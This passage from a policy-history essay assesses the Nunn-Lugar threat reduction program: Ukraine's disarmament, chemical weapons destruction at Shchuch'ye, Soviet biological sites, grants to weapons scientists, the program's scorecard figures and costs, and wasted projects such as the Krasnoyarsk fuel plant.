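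Ukraine lacked the launch codes, so it did not give up a usable deterrent in 1994, and it probably could not have turned the arsenal into one that lasted twenty years. It did have physical custody of the warheads, a factory that built long-range missiles, and engineers who could maintain them. American officials at the time believed it might have been able to gain control of the launch system. The warheads were the bigger obstacle. Most would have expired years before 2014, so to deter the annexation of Crimea, Ukraine would have needed to build a warhead industry while nearly bankrupt and against the wishes of both Russia and the United States. Russia might also have attacked before Ukraine finished.

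It is less clear whether Ukraine could have obtained better terms. Yuri Kostenko, who negotiated with Russia in 1993 as Ukraine's environment minister, later argued that it could have. It seems possible that Ukraine could have gotten more money or fuel, since Washington and Moscow both badly wanted START to take effect. An American promise to defend Ukraine does not seem to have been possible, because the Americans had refused even a treaty.

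For a state that receives a similar offer of help, the timing of the benefits may matter as much as their size. Ukraine received reactor fuel on a schedule that matched its warhead shipments, so it could have halted the shipments if Russia had stopped sending fuel. In May 1996, a dispute over debt relief nearly stopped the last shipment before the two governments settled it. The security assurances, however, had to hold for decades after that shipment, and when Russia broke them, Ukraine had no warheads left to withhold.

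## Did the program work for chemical and biological weapons?

Ukraine could send its warheads to Russia by train, but Russia had nowhere to send its chemical weapons. Its government also planned not to move them between depots, so each depot needed a destruction plant nearby. The Nunn-Lugar program paid for most of one plant, which opened years late but destroyed the weapons it was built to destroy. On biological weapons, the program did well in Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan, where the governments wanted the Soviet sites gone, but never gained access to the Russian military's own laboratories.

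### The plant at Shchuch'ye

Russia stored its 40,000 tons of chemical agents at seven depots. About four-fifths were nerve agents, such as sarin, and the rest were blister agents, such as mustard gas. The depot near Shchuch'ye, in western Siberia, held 5,440 tons, or 14 percent of the total. Most of the agent there was in artillery shells, which the army kept in long wood and metal sheds. Many of the shells were small enough to fit in a suitcase, and Harahan writes that a thief could easily have made a detonator for one.

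Harold Smith, the Pentagon official in charge, first offered to send Russia several large incinerators so that it could start burning its chemical weapons almost at once. When the Russians refused, he suggested starting with missiles that could deliver nerve agents quickly, and then asked for a site that already had roads, power and skilled workers. They refused those ideas too, and Smith later wrote that they had rejected the American position "in toto". General Stanislav Petrov, whose troops guarded the weapons, wanted the United States to build a pilot plant at Shchuch'ye using a Russian process that nobody had tried outside a laboratory.

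Smith would not pay for a plant until scientists had tested the process. American and Russian teams tried it together in Maryland and then in a Russian military laboratory, and it worked. In July 1996 the two governments agreed to build the plant. It would destroy a shell in four steps:

1. A machine drills into the shell and drains the nerve agent.
2. Workers decontaminate the empty casing.
3. A chemical reaction neutralizes the agent.
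4. Workers mix the product with bitumen, a kind of tar, which sets into a solid they can store.

The House of Representatives blocked funding for the plant in 1999 and 2000. Members objected, correctly, that Russia was paying almost nothing to destroy its own weapons. Russia spent about $16 million nationwide on chemical weapons destruction in 2000. In May of that year, it missed the Chemical Weapons Convention's deadline for destroying the first 1 percent of its stockpile.

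According to GAO, the freeze delayed the start of construction from March 2001 to March 2003. Congress also set conditions for releasing the money. Russia had to give a full and accurate account of its stockpile, spend at least $25 million a year, and produce a practical plan for destroying its nerve agents. It also had to destroy or convert two former production plants, and other countries had to help pay for roads and utilities.

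Russian spending rose to almost $400 million in 2005. The freeze may have contributed, but so did other events. In 2001 President Putin moved the work from the Defense Ministry to a civilian-led agency. After the September 11 attacks, other governments became more worried about terrorists obtaining such weapons, and they promised Russia money at the 2002 G8 summit. The freeze also left nearly two million portable nerve gas shells in their sheds for two more years.

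By April 2006, foreign donors had committed almost $2 billion.

| Donor | Committed | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $1,039 million | The plant at Shchuch'ye |
| Italy | $440 million | A plant at Pochep |
| Germany | $234 million | Equipment for plants at Gorny and Kambarka |
| United Kingdom | $141 million | Utilities and equipment, mostly at Shchuch'ye |
| Canada | $89 million | Utilities, railway and equipment at Shchuch'ye |
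| Thirteen others | $45 million | Smaller projects |

Russia paid for a second destruction building at Shchuch'ye, almost identical to the one the United States funded. NTI, Nunn's nonprofit, gave $1 million for a railway bridge.

The estimated cost to the United States rose from $750 million to more than $1 billion. Russian officials helped choose which Russian companies could bid, so there was little competition. An executive at the first major subcontractor embezzled millions of dollars, and the company went bankrupt in 2005. The only remaining bidder for the main building then asked for $310 million, although the Pentagon had budgeted only $71 million. The American contractor, Parsons, canceled the tender and started again, and the delay cost more than $3 million a month.

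In 2004 a reorganization of the Russian government abolished the office that approved tax exemptions for American equipment, and none got through for more than six months. Russia had also promised to connect houses in the town of Shchuch'ye to a new gas line, but it ran the line through the town without connecting them. Most residents couldn't afford a connection, and the Pentagon had to run public outreach offices to keep local people from turning against the plant.

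GAO explained in 1999 that the United States had meant Shchuch'ye to be a pilot plant that would speed up destruction elsewhere in Russia. By that standard it failed, because Russia opened plants at Gorny and Kambarka first, with German help. Russia also preferred to destroy large munitions before small ones, because the treaty measured progress in tons and emptying a large bomb met a deadline faster than emptying hundreds of shells. This left the shells, which would be much more attractive to a thief, until later.

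The Shchuch'ye plant opened in 2009. By early 2014 the Nunn-Lugar program counted more than 1.67 million chemical munitions and 4,129 tons of agent destroyed, nearly all of which must have been at Shchuch'ye. The agent came to about a tenth of Russia's stockpile. Russia continued without American help after the umbrella agreement expired in 2013. On September 27, 2017, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the treaty, announced that Russia had destroyed all 39,967 tons it had declared, five years after the treaty's extended deadline. Kizner was the last of the seven plants to finish (OPCW 2017). There was no closing ceremony at the plant, for reasons that SIPRI's *Celebrating a milestone* calls unclear.

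Russia paid most of the cost of destroying its chemical weapons. It had estimated the total at $5.6 billion, and the United States committed less than a fifth of that. But the United States started paying when Russia would not, and its money went toward destroying the weapons that were easiest to steal.

### Novichok and the limits of a declaration

The international inspectors verified the destruction of the weapons Russia had declared, but Russia had never declared any of the Novichoks, a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists had developed in secret. In March 2018, less than six months after the announcement, someone used a Novichok to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter Yulia in the English city of Salisbury. They survived, but a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died that July after her partner found a perfume bottle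 that contained the poison. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence for the Salisbury attack. In August 2020 the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny nearly died from a nerve agent of the same family. Russia denied involvement in both cases.

The poisonings suggest that Russia kept the knowledge and some means of production, and that its declaration was incomplete. They are poor evidence of a large hidden stockpile, because an assassin needs only a tiny amount of nerve agent, which a well-equipped laboratory can make. The Nunn-Lugar program had paid to dismantle production facilities at Volgograd and Novocheboksarsk, which made it harder to produce thousands of tons again but would not stop a chemist from making a few grams.

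Russia also still uses chemicals in war. *Time To Fund the OPCW* (Erath 2026) reprints a letter in which arms control experts count almost 14,000 reported incidents in Ukraine since 2022. The United States and several European governments say Russian forces have used riot control agents and chloropicrin, a choking and vomiting agent from the First World War. Russia could have obtained both without the old stockpile. Destroying the stockpile kept nerve gas shells away from thieves and terrorists, but it did not make the Russian government give up chemical weapons.

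### Stepnogorsk

The Soviet Union joined the treaty banning biological weapons in the 1970s and then moved part of its weapons work into institutes that looked civilian. The Belfer Center's *Lessons from Kazakhstan* quotes a 1992 American memo that lists plague, anthrax, cholera and smallpox among the diseases Soviet scientists had studied as weapons. They had also tried to genetically engineer germs that could defeat medical countermeasures. In April 1992, Yeltsin ordered an end to all offensive work.

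One of the largest sites was at Stepnogorsk, a closed city in northern Kazakhstan. In wartime, its plant could have produced more than 300 tons of anthrax in about ten months. Ken Alibek, who had worked there before emigrating to the United States, wrote that his job was to create the most efficient anthrax production line in the world.

With American help, Kazakhstan first tried to convert the plant to make vaccines and pesticides. The site was remote and very expensive to heat, and the partners disagreed about what it should become. After Congress stopped paying for conversion, American officials advised Kazakhstan to destroy much of the equipment instead. Some Kazakh experts objected, but President Nazarbayev sided with the Americans because he wanted to show that his country was keeping to the treaty.

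Dismantling began in 1999 and took about a year. One of the drying machines weighed more than 200 tons. The buildings had been without heat, water or electricity for five years, and in winter the disinfectant froze.

Dismantling the Biomedpreparat plant was probably the program's clearest success with biological weapons, partly because the plant, like a missile site, was enormous, and any visitor could see that the machines were gone. But NTI's *Joint Stock Company Biomedpreparat Engineering Center* reports that many of the biotechnology specialists had left after Moscow stopped paying for the plant, which means much of the expertise was gone years before the dryers were removed.

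### Vozrozhdeniya Island

From 1936 to 1992 the Soviet military tested germ weapons in the open air on Vozrozhdeniya Island in the Aral Sea, which Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan now share. NTI's *Vozrozhdeniye Open-Air Test Site* lists plague, smallpox and anthrax among the agents. The military chose the island because it was hot, dry and far from any city. In the late 1980s the military also buried large quantities of anthrax there.

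But the Aral Sea was drying up. The island had grown from 200 square kilometers to 2,000 by 1990, and Kazakh scientists expected it to join the mainland by 2010. Animals, scavengers or terrorists could then walk to the burial pits. American specialists who visited in 1995 confirmed that the field laboratory was gone, but three years later it emerged that some of the buried spores were still alive.

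In October 2001, weeks after the September 11 attacks, the United States and Uzbekistan agreed to spend up to $6 million to destroy the live spores and dismantle what was left of the laboratory. Officials defined the job this way because Congress had barred the program from paying for environmental cleanup. A team treated the pits in 2002.

Kazakhstan repeatedly asked Russia for records of what the military had tested on the island and where, but Russia never supplied them, so Kazakhstan had to rely on unofficial publications. At Degelen Mountain, by contrast, Russian scientists had eventually told the Americans where to find the plutonium.

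### The laboratories that stayed closed

Some of the germ weapons tested on the island came from Soviet Defense Ministry laboratories in Kirov, Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg) and Zagorsk (now Sergiev Posad). All three are in Russia, which never opened them to the Nunn-Lugar program. In 1992 Russia, the United States and Britain agreed to work toward visits to one another's military biological sites, but could not agree on the rules.

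Russia was more willing to open its civilian institutes. The program paid for better security at several Russian centers for virology and biotechnology, and it worked in Russian government laboratories until 2014.

NTI's *Kazakhstan Biological Overview* calls the Kazakh government "remarkably open" about its old biological sites. Kazakhstan could be open because the secrets were Moscow's. The Russian military had its own treaty violations to hide, so the program had the least access to its laboratories. These were also the most worrying, because the United States could not tell without visits whether the violations had stopped.

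### Why germs are harder to check than shells

Access to biological sites would have helped inspectors less than access to chemical depots did. A fermenter, the tank in which bacteria multiply, works equally well for anthrax and for a vaccine, so an inspector who finds one has to work out what the owner means to do with it. The plant at Stepnogorsk had also made vaccines and medicines.

Counting the stock of pathogens is not much use either, because a biologist can regrow a stock of bacteria from one vial small enough to fit in a pocket. Russia would need a large factory and several years to replace the nerve agent at Shchuch'ye. Vogel's *Pathogen Proliferation Threats from the Former Soviet Bioweapons Complex* describes the difficulty of safeguarding biological material as inherent.

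It matters which strain an attacker gets, though. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to attack people with anthrax in the 1990s but had only a harmless strain. With a lethal one, the attack would probably have succeeded, according to the Belfer Center. This was the best argument for the program's later biological work, which aimed to move dangerous strains out of scattered, badly protected collections. Some Kazakh laboratories had doors without locks. A new central laboratory near Almaty was supposed to hold all of the country's most dangerous strains securely.

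By May 2013 the program had secured 47 of the 82 laboratories it planned to, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. This figure is much harder to interpret than a count of missiles, because it shows how many buildings were better protected, but nobody could know whether a worker had already taken a vial home in the early 1990s.

### Paying the scientists

The last part of the problem was the scientists' expertise. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* reports that about 300 scientists from Biopreparat, the nominally civilian organization behind much of the Soviet program, had emigrated to the United States, Europe and elsewhere. Nobody knew how many had gone to countries that might want biological weapons. Igor Domaradskij, a former director of a Biopreparat institute, wrote in his memoir that in March 1992 he was so desperate for work that he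 offered his services to the Chinese embassy in Moscow.

The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia founded the International Science and Technology Center, which opened in Moscow in 1994. Teams of scientists applied for grants for civilian research, and each team had to include some weapons researchers. By the end of 2007 the center had funded 2,578 projects, worth $785 million, with 69,218 participants. That is about $11,000 per participant over more than a decade, and some of it paid for equipment. The center also supported scientists from Stepnogorsk between other projects.

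From 1991 to 2008, the United States spent more than $1.2 billion on all its efforts to stop weapons expertise from spreading, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Politics, bureaucracy, and the proliferation of nuclear knowledge*. The question was whether this spending changed what scientists were willing to do.

The State Department paid Deborah Yarsike Ball, an analyst at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, and Theodore Gerber, a sociologist at the University of Wisconsin, to evaluate the center. Between November 2002 and January 2003, interviewers questioned 602 physicists, chemists and biologists at twenty Russian institutes. Among other things, they asked whether the scientists would consider working in Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea.

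Ball and Gerber (2005), in *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, report that about a fifth would. The Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, a summary of a lecture by Ball, breaks this down:

| Group | Would consider moving to one of the four countries |
|---|---|
| All scientists | 21% |
| Had received a Western grant | 12% |
| Had not received a Western grant | 25% |

Scientists with Western grants were also less willing to go than those with only Russian ones. Weapons researchers were as willing as their colleagues. Ball concluded that "the programs work".

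The survey was careful in many ways. Interviewers drew names at random within each group, and only 52 people refused to take part. The researchers deliberately interviewed more grant recipients than a random sample would have contained, and weighted the answers to correct for this. But there are good reasons to think the grants' effect was smaller than the gap of 13 percentage points.

Scientists competed for the center's grants, so the winners probably had better prospects in Russia to begin with and less reason to leave. A stronger test would compare teams that barely won a grant with teams that barely missed one. The interviewers also told people the study was meant to evaluate Western aid, which gave recipients a reason to say what the donors hoped to hear.

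The sample would also have missed anyone who had already gone to Iran. Gerber and Ball (2008), in *Scientists in a Changed Institutional Environment*, explain that they had to replace 130 of the scientists they first selected because these were working abroad or somewhere else far away. Another 83 had left their institutes.

Russia's atomic energy ministry refused to let the researchers into its institutes, so the survey covered none of the people who designed nuclear weapons there. In 2004 the researchers got into eleven closed biological institutes, but only on the condition that the institutes' own employees did the interviewing. A scientist who would consider working for North Korea would have had to admit it to a colleague. Gerber and Ball left those 600 interviews out of their 2008 analysis because they could not judge how reliable the answers were.

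The grants probably did make some scientists less willing to leave, and they were cheap compared with the plant at Shchuch'ye. But being willing to consider a job is very different from taking one, and about one in eight grant recipients still said they would consider it. A study published by the National Academies Press notes that one or two people like Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who gave the Soviet Union the secrets of the American atomic bomb, could do serious damage. Scientists can also pass on what they know without emigrating. Parrish and Robinson (2000) argue that teaching had become a growing part of the problem, citing a training program for Iranian students at a technical university in St. Petersburg that the Russian government shut down in 1998.

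### The accusations about Ukraine

In 2005, the United States began helping Ukraine detect diseases and protect its laboratories. After invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia claimed that these laboratories were part of a secret biological weapons program. It had made similar claims about the central laboratory in Kazakhstan years earlier.

In March 2022 the UN's disarmament chief told the Security Council that the UN knew of no biological weapons program in Ukraine. That November, Russia asked the Council to set up an investigation. Only China voted with Russia, while the United States, Britain and France voted against and the other ten members abstained. The vote shows that Russia had persuaded few governments, but it doesn't establish what happened in any laboratory.

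Russia's own conduct is stronger evidence. In 2014 it seized two Ukrainian laboratories that the program had upgraded, and it has not let Ukraine back in, so its specialists had eight years before the 2022 invasion to search them for signs of weapons work. Russian officials also knew what this kind of American help involved, because they had accepted it in their own laboratories.

The accusations were effective because they started from facts. The Pentagon had paid for the work, and the laboratories did keep dangerous germs. The Pentagon paid because Congress had funded the program as defense spending from the start. The laboratories had the germs because doctors and vets need samples to diagnose disease, and because the program was trying to gather them in fewer, safer places. But a contract between the Pentagon and a Ukrainian laboratory that keeps anthrax samples looks bad to anyone who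 doesn't know this history.

*Lessons from Kazakhstan*, whose authors include Andrew Weber, the diplomat who visited the uranium store at Ulba, recommends letting journalists and outside experts into such laboratories. That is sensible, and Russia has never offered similar access to its military laboratories. But visitors would see freezers and fermenters, which both public health and weapons laboratories need, so a government that wanted to could keep making the accusation after any visit.

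## What did the program achieve, and what did it waste?

The Pentagon published a running tally, which it called the scorecard, of the missiles it had helped to destroy. The last edition before the umbrella agreement with Russia expired was the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Nunn–Lugar CTR Scorecard* (2013), which covers work up to May 31, 2013. Here are its main figures beside those of December 2009.

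| | Total in about 1994 | Eliminated by December 2009 | Eliminated by May 2013 | Target for 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads (deactivated only) | 13,300 | 7,514 | 7,616 | 9,265 |
| Intercontinental missiles | 1,473 | 768 | 926 | 1,288 |
| Submarine-launched missiles | 936 | 651 | 695 | 748 |
| Bombers | 233 | 155 | 155 | 155 |
| Nuclear missile submarines | 48 | 32 | 33 | 40 |

The 2013 edition also lists 498 missile silos, 197 mobile launchers, 492 launch tubes on submarines and 906 nuclear missiles carried by aircraft.

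### What the scorecard counted

The warhead figure, 7,616, is the most impressive and the easiest to misread, because it counts warheads that crews had only taken off their delivery vehicles. Russia dismantled warheads out of American sight, and the treaties of the time did not require it to dismantle any, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nunn Lugar's Unfinished Agenda*. Some of the 7,616 may therefore have stayed intact in storage for years, though they were no longer ready to launch. Destroying the missiles made this less dangerous, because Russia had fewer missiles to put them back on.

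The other figures in the table count hardware that inspectors could watch crews destroy, but they overlap. Scrapping one submarine can add to the totals for submarines, launch tubes, missiles and warheads, so adding up the whole scorecard would count the same weapon several times. The scorecard also lists 616 trainloads of warheads that the program helped move to safer storage or to dismantling plants, and a warhead that traveled twice would be part of two trainloads.

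The program deactivated most of the warheads early. It had deactivated 6,564 by the end of 2004, including 312 that year (Lugar, 2005, *Nunn-Lugar deactivated more than 300 nuclear warheads in 2004*). It deactivated another 950 in the next five years, and only 102 between December 2009 and May 2013.

The percentages on the scorecard are less reliable than the counts. In January 2013 the Defense Threat Reduction Agency reported that it had met 87 percent of its target for intercontinental missiles. By May the figure was 72 percent, although crews had destroyed 16 more missiles, because the agency had raised the target from 1,041 to 1,288. Bombers reached 100 percent because the target was only 155 of the original 233. The warhead count also fell slightly, presumably because the agency corrected a mistake. The agency's *Nunn–Lugar CTR Scorecard* (2012) lists 7,619 deactivated warheads as of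 June 2012, three more than the final edition.

The starting totals also differ between sources. The Congressional Research Service counts just over 11,000 deployed strategic warheads in 1991, while the scorecard lists 13,300 for 1994. The Arms Control Association's *Nunn-Lugar at 15* lists 61 missile submarines for 1990, compared with 48 on the scorecard. The Pentagon may have included warheads that were no longer deployed and left out submarines that had already been retired.

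### What it cost

Congress authorized $8.79 billion for the Defense Department's program from fiscal 1992 through 2012. The Congressional Research Service labels this sum as ending in 2010, but its yearly figures reach it only in 2012. Adding the Energy Department's $6.4 billion gives about $15 billion, but the Energy Department's figure runs to 2014 and includes work outside the former Soviet Union. The two departments probably spent between $12 billion and $15 billion in the former Soviet Union itself.

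The program cost very little compared with the American defense budget. In fiscal 1998 Congress authorized $382 million for the Defense Department's program. That was about 0.14 percent of the $274.3 billion the United States spent on its military that year, according to SIPRI's *Military expenditure by region and country, in constant US dollars, 1992–2001*. The Arms Control Association pointed out at the time that the program's first seven years together cost less than the Pentagon was spending each year on missile defense research.

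A rough cost per weapon is possible because the Congressional Research Service lists what Congress provided for eliminating strategic weapons:

- $1,745.9 million for Russia
- $590.8 million for Ukraine
- $64.6 million for Kazakhstan
- $3.3 million for Belarus

The total is $2,404.6 million. The final scorecard lists 926 intercontinental missiles, 695 submarine-launched missiles and 155 bombers, or 1,776 in all. The total works out to about $1.35 million for each missile or bomber, or about $316,000 for each of the 7,616 warheads.

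Costs varied widely around these averages. Belarus cost almost nothing because its missiles were mobile and were driven to Russia. Ukraine had to deal with 176 missiles and 44 bombers on its own soil, at a cost of about $2.7 million each. The work there was still unfinished in 2012, when the United States was paying to store 160 rocket motors from Ukraine's SS-24s because the two governments had taken years to agree on how to dispose of the fuel.

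The averages also leave out what the recipients paid, and they give the program full credit for every weapon it helped destroy. They include spending on silos and submarines, which aren't counted among the weapons destroyed, and nearly $200 million for two projects that destroyed nothing. The $1.35 million figure shows that the work was cheap compared with building the weapons or defending against them, but not how much it would have cost to destroy another missile.

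### What would have happened without the program

START allowed each side 6,000 strategic warheads under its counting rules. The former Soviet forces had about 11,000 deployed in 1991, so they already had to remove roughly 5,000, about two-thirds of the number on the program's final scorecard. Later treaties covered some of the rest. In 2005, for example, Russia added missiles to the American-funded destruction schedule to meet the terms of the 2002 Moscow Treaty. Most of the weapons on the scorecard were therefore ones that Russia or Ukraine had promised to give up anyway.

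The aid helped Russia pay to destroy missiles it had already promised to eliminate. Soviet crews had eliminated more than 1,800 shorter-range missiles by 1990 without American aid, but that was before the economy collapsed. The Arms Control Association estimated that the aid put Russia up to two years ahead in complying with START, a modest gain given that this work took the largest part of the elimination budget. Old missiles wear out, and Russia could not afford to replace most of them, so many would have left service even without American help.

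The money made more difference where no treaty applied. START did not require anyone to put alarms on a warhead store or count the uranium in a laboratory. The table lists the main kinds of work. Its third column is a judgment based on what the governments did when no American money was available.

| Work | Did START require it? | Would the owner have done it alone? | What American money changed |
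|---|---|---|---|
| Destroying missiles, bombers and submarines in Russia | Mostly | Probably, but later | Sped it up, perhaps by two years |
| Destroying missiles, bombers and silos in Ukraine | Yes | Not in the 1990s | Made the agreement affordable |
| Dismantling warheads in Russia | No | Yes, and it did | Safer transport and storage |
| Securing warhead stores | No | Slowly and in part | Better security at 24 sites |
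| Securing fissile material | No | Very little in the 1990s | Much of the improvement |
| Removing uranium from Ulba and sealing in plutonium at Degelen | No | Probably not | Made it possible |

Securing the warhead storage sites became a late success, after Russia had left most of the American fencing unused. An access agreement in February 2003 let American staff visit some of the sites and plan the work. At Bratislava two years later, Bush and Putin agreed to speed up the work, and Russia then listed all the sites that still needed help. The Defense and Energy Departments took on 15 of them and finished by the end of 2008. By 2010 the Pentagon had put about $832 million into warhead storage, or roughly $35 million for each of the 24 sites on its scorecard, though this also paid for training and maintenance.

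Lugar made a stronger claim for the program, writing that without it weapons and materials "inevitably would be stolen, sold, or diverted" (Lugar, in *The Next Steps in U.S. Nonproliferation Policy*). "Inevitably" is too strong. By early 2003, the buildings in the weapons complex that Russia kept closed had gone more than a decade without the Energy Department's help, and no theft of a bomb's worth of material from them has come to light. This is weak evidence, because the buildings were in closed cities with more guards than a civilian institute had, and a theft could have gone unnoticed. The program reduced a serious risk, but nobody knows how likely disaster was without it.

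### Fissile material and the known thefts

By January 2003, the Energy Department had finished work on 99 Russian buildings, or 41 percent of those on its list, and had helped protect 38 percent of Russia's weapons-usable material. Around 2007, the Armed Forces Journal's *See no evil* put the protected amount at 260 tons, or 43 percent.

In February 2007, GAO reported progress at the Russian sites but doubted that the improvements would last once American money stopped. It told the department to change how it measured progress and to start tracking whether Russia could maintain the systems on its own.

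The thefts of nuclear material discovered in the 1990s were small. In 1992 an engineer at the Luch institute in Podolsk, near Moscow, took home about 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, a little at a time. Nobody noticed because the institute's accounts allowed for some loss in processing, and the police caught him by chance. In August 1994 German police seized about 360 grams of plutonium that had arrived at Munich airport on a flight from Moscow. That December, Czech police found 2.7 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in a car in Prague.

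The uranium from Podolsk and Prague together came to less than a fifth of the 24 kilograms needed for a simple bomb, but all three cases are known only because someone got caught. Podolsk also shows why accounting mattered as much as fences. The engineer was allowed in the building, so a better fence would not have stopped him, but a careful inventory probably would have.

### The fuel that went into space

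The program's most notorious failure began when Russia asked for help disposing of 30,000 metric tons of heptyl, a rocket fuel, and 123,000 tons of the oxidizers that make such fuel burn. Crews must drain a liquid-fueled missile before they can cut it up, and Russia was running out of places to put the fuel. The Pentagon first promised mobile incinerators. In 1994 it switched to a plant that would turn the fuel into commercial chemicals and chose a site at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia.

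The plant was almost ready in early 2002, when Russian space officials admitted that Russia had already used most of the fuel to launch rockets.

The loss is usually put at $95 million. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Cooperative Threat Reduction Program Liquid Propellant Disposition Project* (2002) gives $95.5 million, of which $85.4 million was spent on the fuel plant and $10.1 million on an oxidizer plant that never got past the design stage. GAO put the total at more than $95 million in 2005, though it relied partly on the Inspector General's work. Another $41.7 million had paid for railcars, containers and transport, and this was not all wasted, because the fuel did leave the missile bases.

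The United States had clear signs that Russia might use the fuel itself. In December 1992 Russian officials told the Pentagon that they planned to use about 3,000 tons of it for space launches, though Pentagon officials later told GAO that the Russians had said it could not be used that way. In September 1993 the United States signed an agreement that let Russia sell commercial launches to foreign customers. One part of the American government was helping to create a market for the fuel while another was preparing to pay for its disposal. From 1995 to June 2002 Russia launched 102 heptyl-fueled rockets, which burned 12,500 tons of the fuel. Rocket engine tests may have used a good deal more.

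The agreements did not oblige Russia to deliver any fuel to the plant. The Pentagon had no right to measure what was in the storage tanks, and its officials told the Inspector General that they had never asked for that right. Audit teams checked the serial numbers on the American containers but had neither the equipment nor the training to look inside, so they wrote down what their Russian escorts told them.

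Russian officials were also badly coordinated. The Defense Ministry owned the fuel and was selling it to a rocket manufacturer, while the space agency dealt with the Americans. The space agency's project manager said he learned of the sales only in December 2001. He assigned 75 percent of the blame for not telling the Pentagon sooner to the Defense Ministry and 25 percent to his own agency. The agency's official reply fairly pointed out that the plant should have been running by the end of 1997.

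The Pentagon was soon paying more than $197,000 a month to guard and maintain an idle plant. In February 2003 it decided to dismantle the plant and sell what it could. The fuel had been removed from the missiles anyway, so the failure harmed American taxpayers more than American security.

### The plant that had no land

Solid-fuel missiles posed a different problem, because their fuel is a rubbery block that someone has to burn or wash out. In April 1997 the Pentagon signed a $52.4 million contract with Lockheed Martin for a plant at Perm, in the Urals. The plant was to burn 17,494 tons of fuel from 916 rocket motors in a closed chamber by the end of 2002.

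Two warnings came before the contract. In January a Pentagon panel evaluating the bids said that even American companies had a "rather dismal" record of getting environmental permits for such plants. On April 14 a senior Russian defense official wrote that people in Perm would block the project and that Moscow probably could not overrule them. Perm rejected the project that December. The two governments moved the plant to Votkinsk, in the neighboring Udmurt Republic, where residents also protested. In January 2003 Russia told the Pentagon that the region would not provide the land.

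The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Solid Rocket Motor Disposition Facility Project* (2003) puts the cost at $99.7 million, and GAO agrees on almost $100 million. The timing of the payments is the worst part:

| Period | Paid |
|---|---|
| Until Russian engineers finished a feasibility study in May 1999 | $17.5 million |
| While Russian officials reviewed the study, until mid-2001 | $55.0 million |
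| After they approved it, through April 2003 | $27.2 million |

The Pentagon spent more than four-fifths of the money after the feasibility study was complete, and it never had a site where it could legally build the plant. It got a design, some roads and utilities, and a few buildings. Its project plans did not list the land as a risk until April 2002. The Inspector General could not find out what earlier managers had done about the land, because someone had erased the files from a laptop.

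Together the two projects cost $195.2 million. That was 3.8 percent of the $5.1 billion Congress had appropriated for the Defense Department's program by 2003, and a much larger share of the program's spending on eliminating weapons in Russia. *Brief Commentary on the Termination of the Nunn-Lugar Program* (Dvorkin, 2015) reports that some Russian officials also complained of waste, although most Russians involved were satisfied with the aid.

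### What the Pentagon changed

Both failures happened partly because nobody senior was in charge. The Pentagon's acquisition office was supposed to supervise the projects, but its key posts for this were vacant from 1998 to 2003. The policy office filled in, with little experience of managing construction. After the Krasnoyarsk affair the Pentagon made several changes:

- From July 2002, American and Russian officials met twice a year to go through every project that depended on an unwritten Russian promise.
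- An amended agreement in August 2002 let the Pentagon audit the proceeds of its aid.
- New joint plans stated what each side had to provide, including permits and land.
- Managers divided projects into three phases and needed approval before spending money on the next one.
- For the solid-fuel motors, the Pentagon offered Russia a fixed payment for each motor after it had burned the fuel.

Paying after the work was done was probably the most useful change, because Russia then carried the risk of a local protest or a missing permit. The Inspector General also wanted agreements to specify what would happen if Russia broke them. Pentagon officials agreed to look into penalties but doubted they would be good policy.

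In 2005 GAO found that the program's management had become much better, but warned that a recipient could still change its plans or refuse access. It also found that the Pentagon had completed 77 projects without formally reviewing any of them afterwards, although GAO had recommended such reviews four years earlier.

### Did the aid pay for Russian weapons?

Malcolm Wallop warned in 1991 that American aid would free Russian money for new weapons, a problem known as fungibility. The Cato Institute argued in the 1990s that the savings had gone to new weapons and to the war in Chechnya.

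The argument is strongest for weapons that START already required Russia to destroy, since Russia might have paid for that work itself. The condition that recipients forgo excessive military modernization helped little, because the president had to certify only that they were committed to doing so. Krasnoyarsk is an even better example than the ones Cato used, because American money paid for railcars and containers to remove fuel from the missile bases, and the Russian Defense Ministry then sold the fuel.

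The amounts were not trivial for Russia either. Von Twickel (2012) reported a Russian Foreign Ministry estimate that the program had brought the country about $5 billion in twenty years, which averages $250 million a year. SIPRI estimates that Russia's whole military budget in 1998, its worst year, was worth only $8.8 billion at market exchange rates. An average year's aid would have been nearly 3 percent of that.

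But aid frees a recipient's money only if the recipient would otherwise have spent it on the same work. Russia was barely paying its nuclear scientists and guards, and it missed its first chemical weapons deadline for lack of funds. If the United States paid for a fence that Russia would never have bought, Russia saved no money. Even where Russia would have paid for the work, it saved less than the United States spent, because much of the aid went to American contractors at American prices.

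Russian military spending gives some idea of who was right. The figures below are SIPRI's estimates in constant 1998 dollars. The second column adjusts for Russia's lower prices.

| Year | At market exchange rates | Adjusted for Russian prices |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | $23.2 billion | $80.4 billion |
| 1994 | $19.8 billion | $68.6 billion |
| 1995 | $12.5 billion | $43.4 billion |
| 1996 | $11.4 billion | $39.5 billion |
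| 1998 | $8.8 billion | $30.6 billion |
| 2001 | $12.7 billion | $43.9 billion |

Russian military spending fell by 62 percent between 1992 and 1998. It dropped by more than a third in 1995 alone, the first full year of the war in Chechnya. In an earlier SIPRI estimate, published in *Military expenditure* by Sköns, Loose-Weintraub and colleagues, spending in 1999 was still 53 percent below its 1992 level, even after rising sharply that year. Whatever money the aid freed, it did not produce a military build-up in the 1990s. The aid could still have supported military spending, though, because without it Russia might have had to cut even more.

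The size of the aid is better evidence. Between 1998 and 2001, as a second war in Chechnya began, Russian military spending rose by $3.9 billion at market rates, while Congress's annual authorization for the program in all countries rose by only $61 million. The aid was too small and too steady to explain the increase. Savings on paper also probably did not always become cash for the army. Julian Cooper, in a SIPRI survey by Sköns, Courades Allebeck and colleagues, found a huge gap in the 1990s between the military budgets Russia adopted and what it actually spent.

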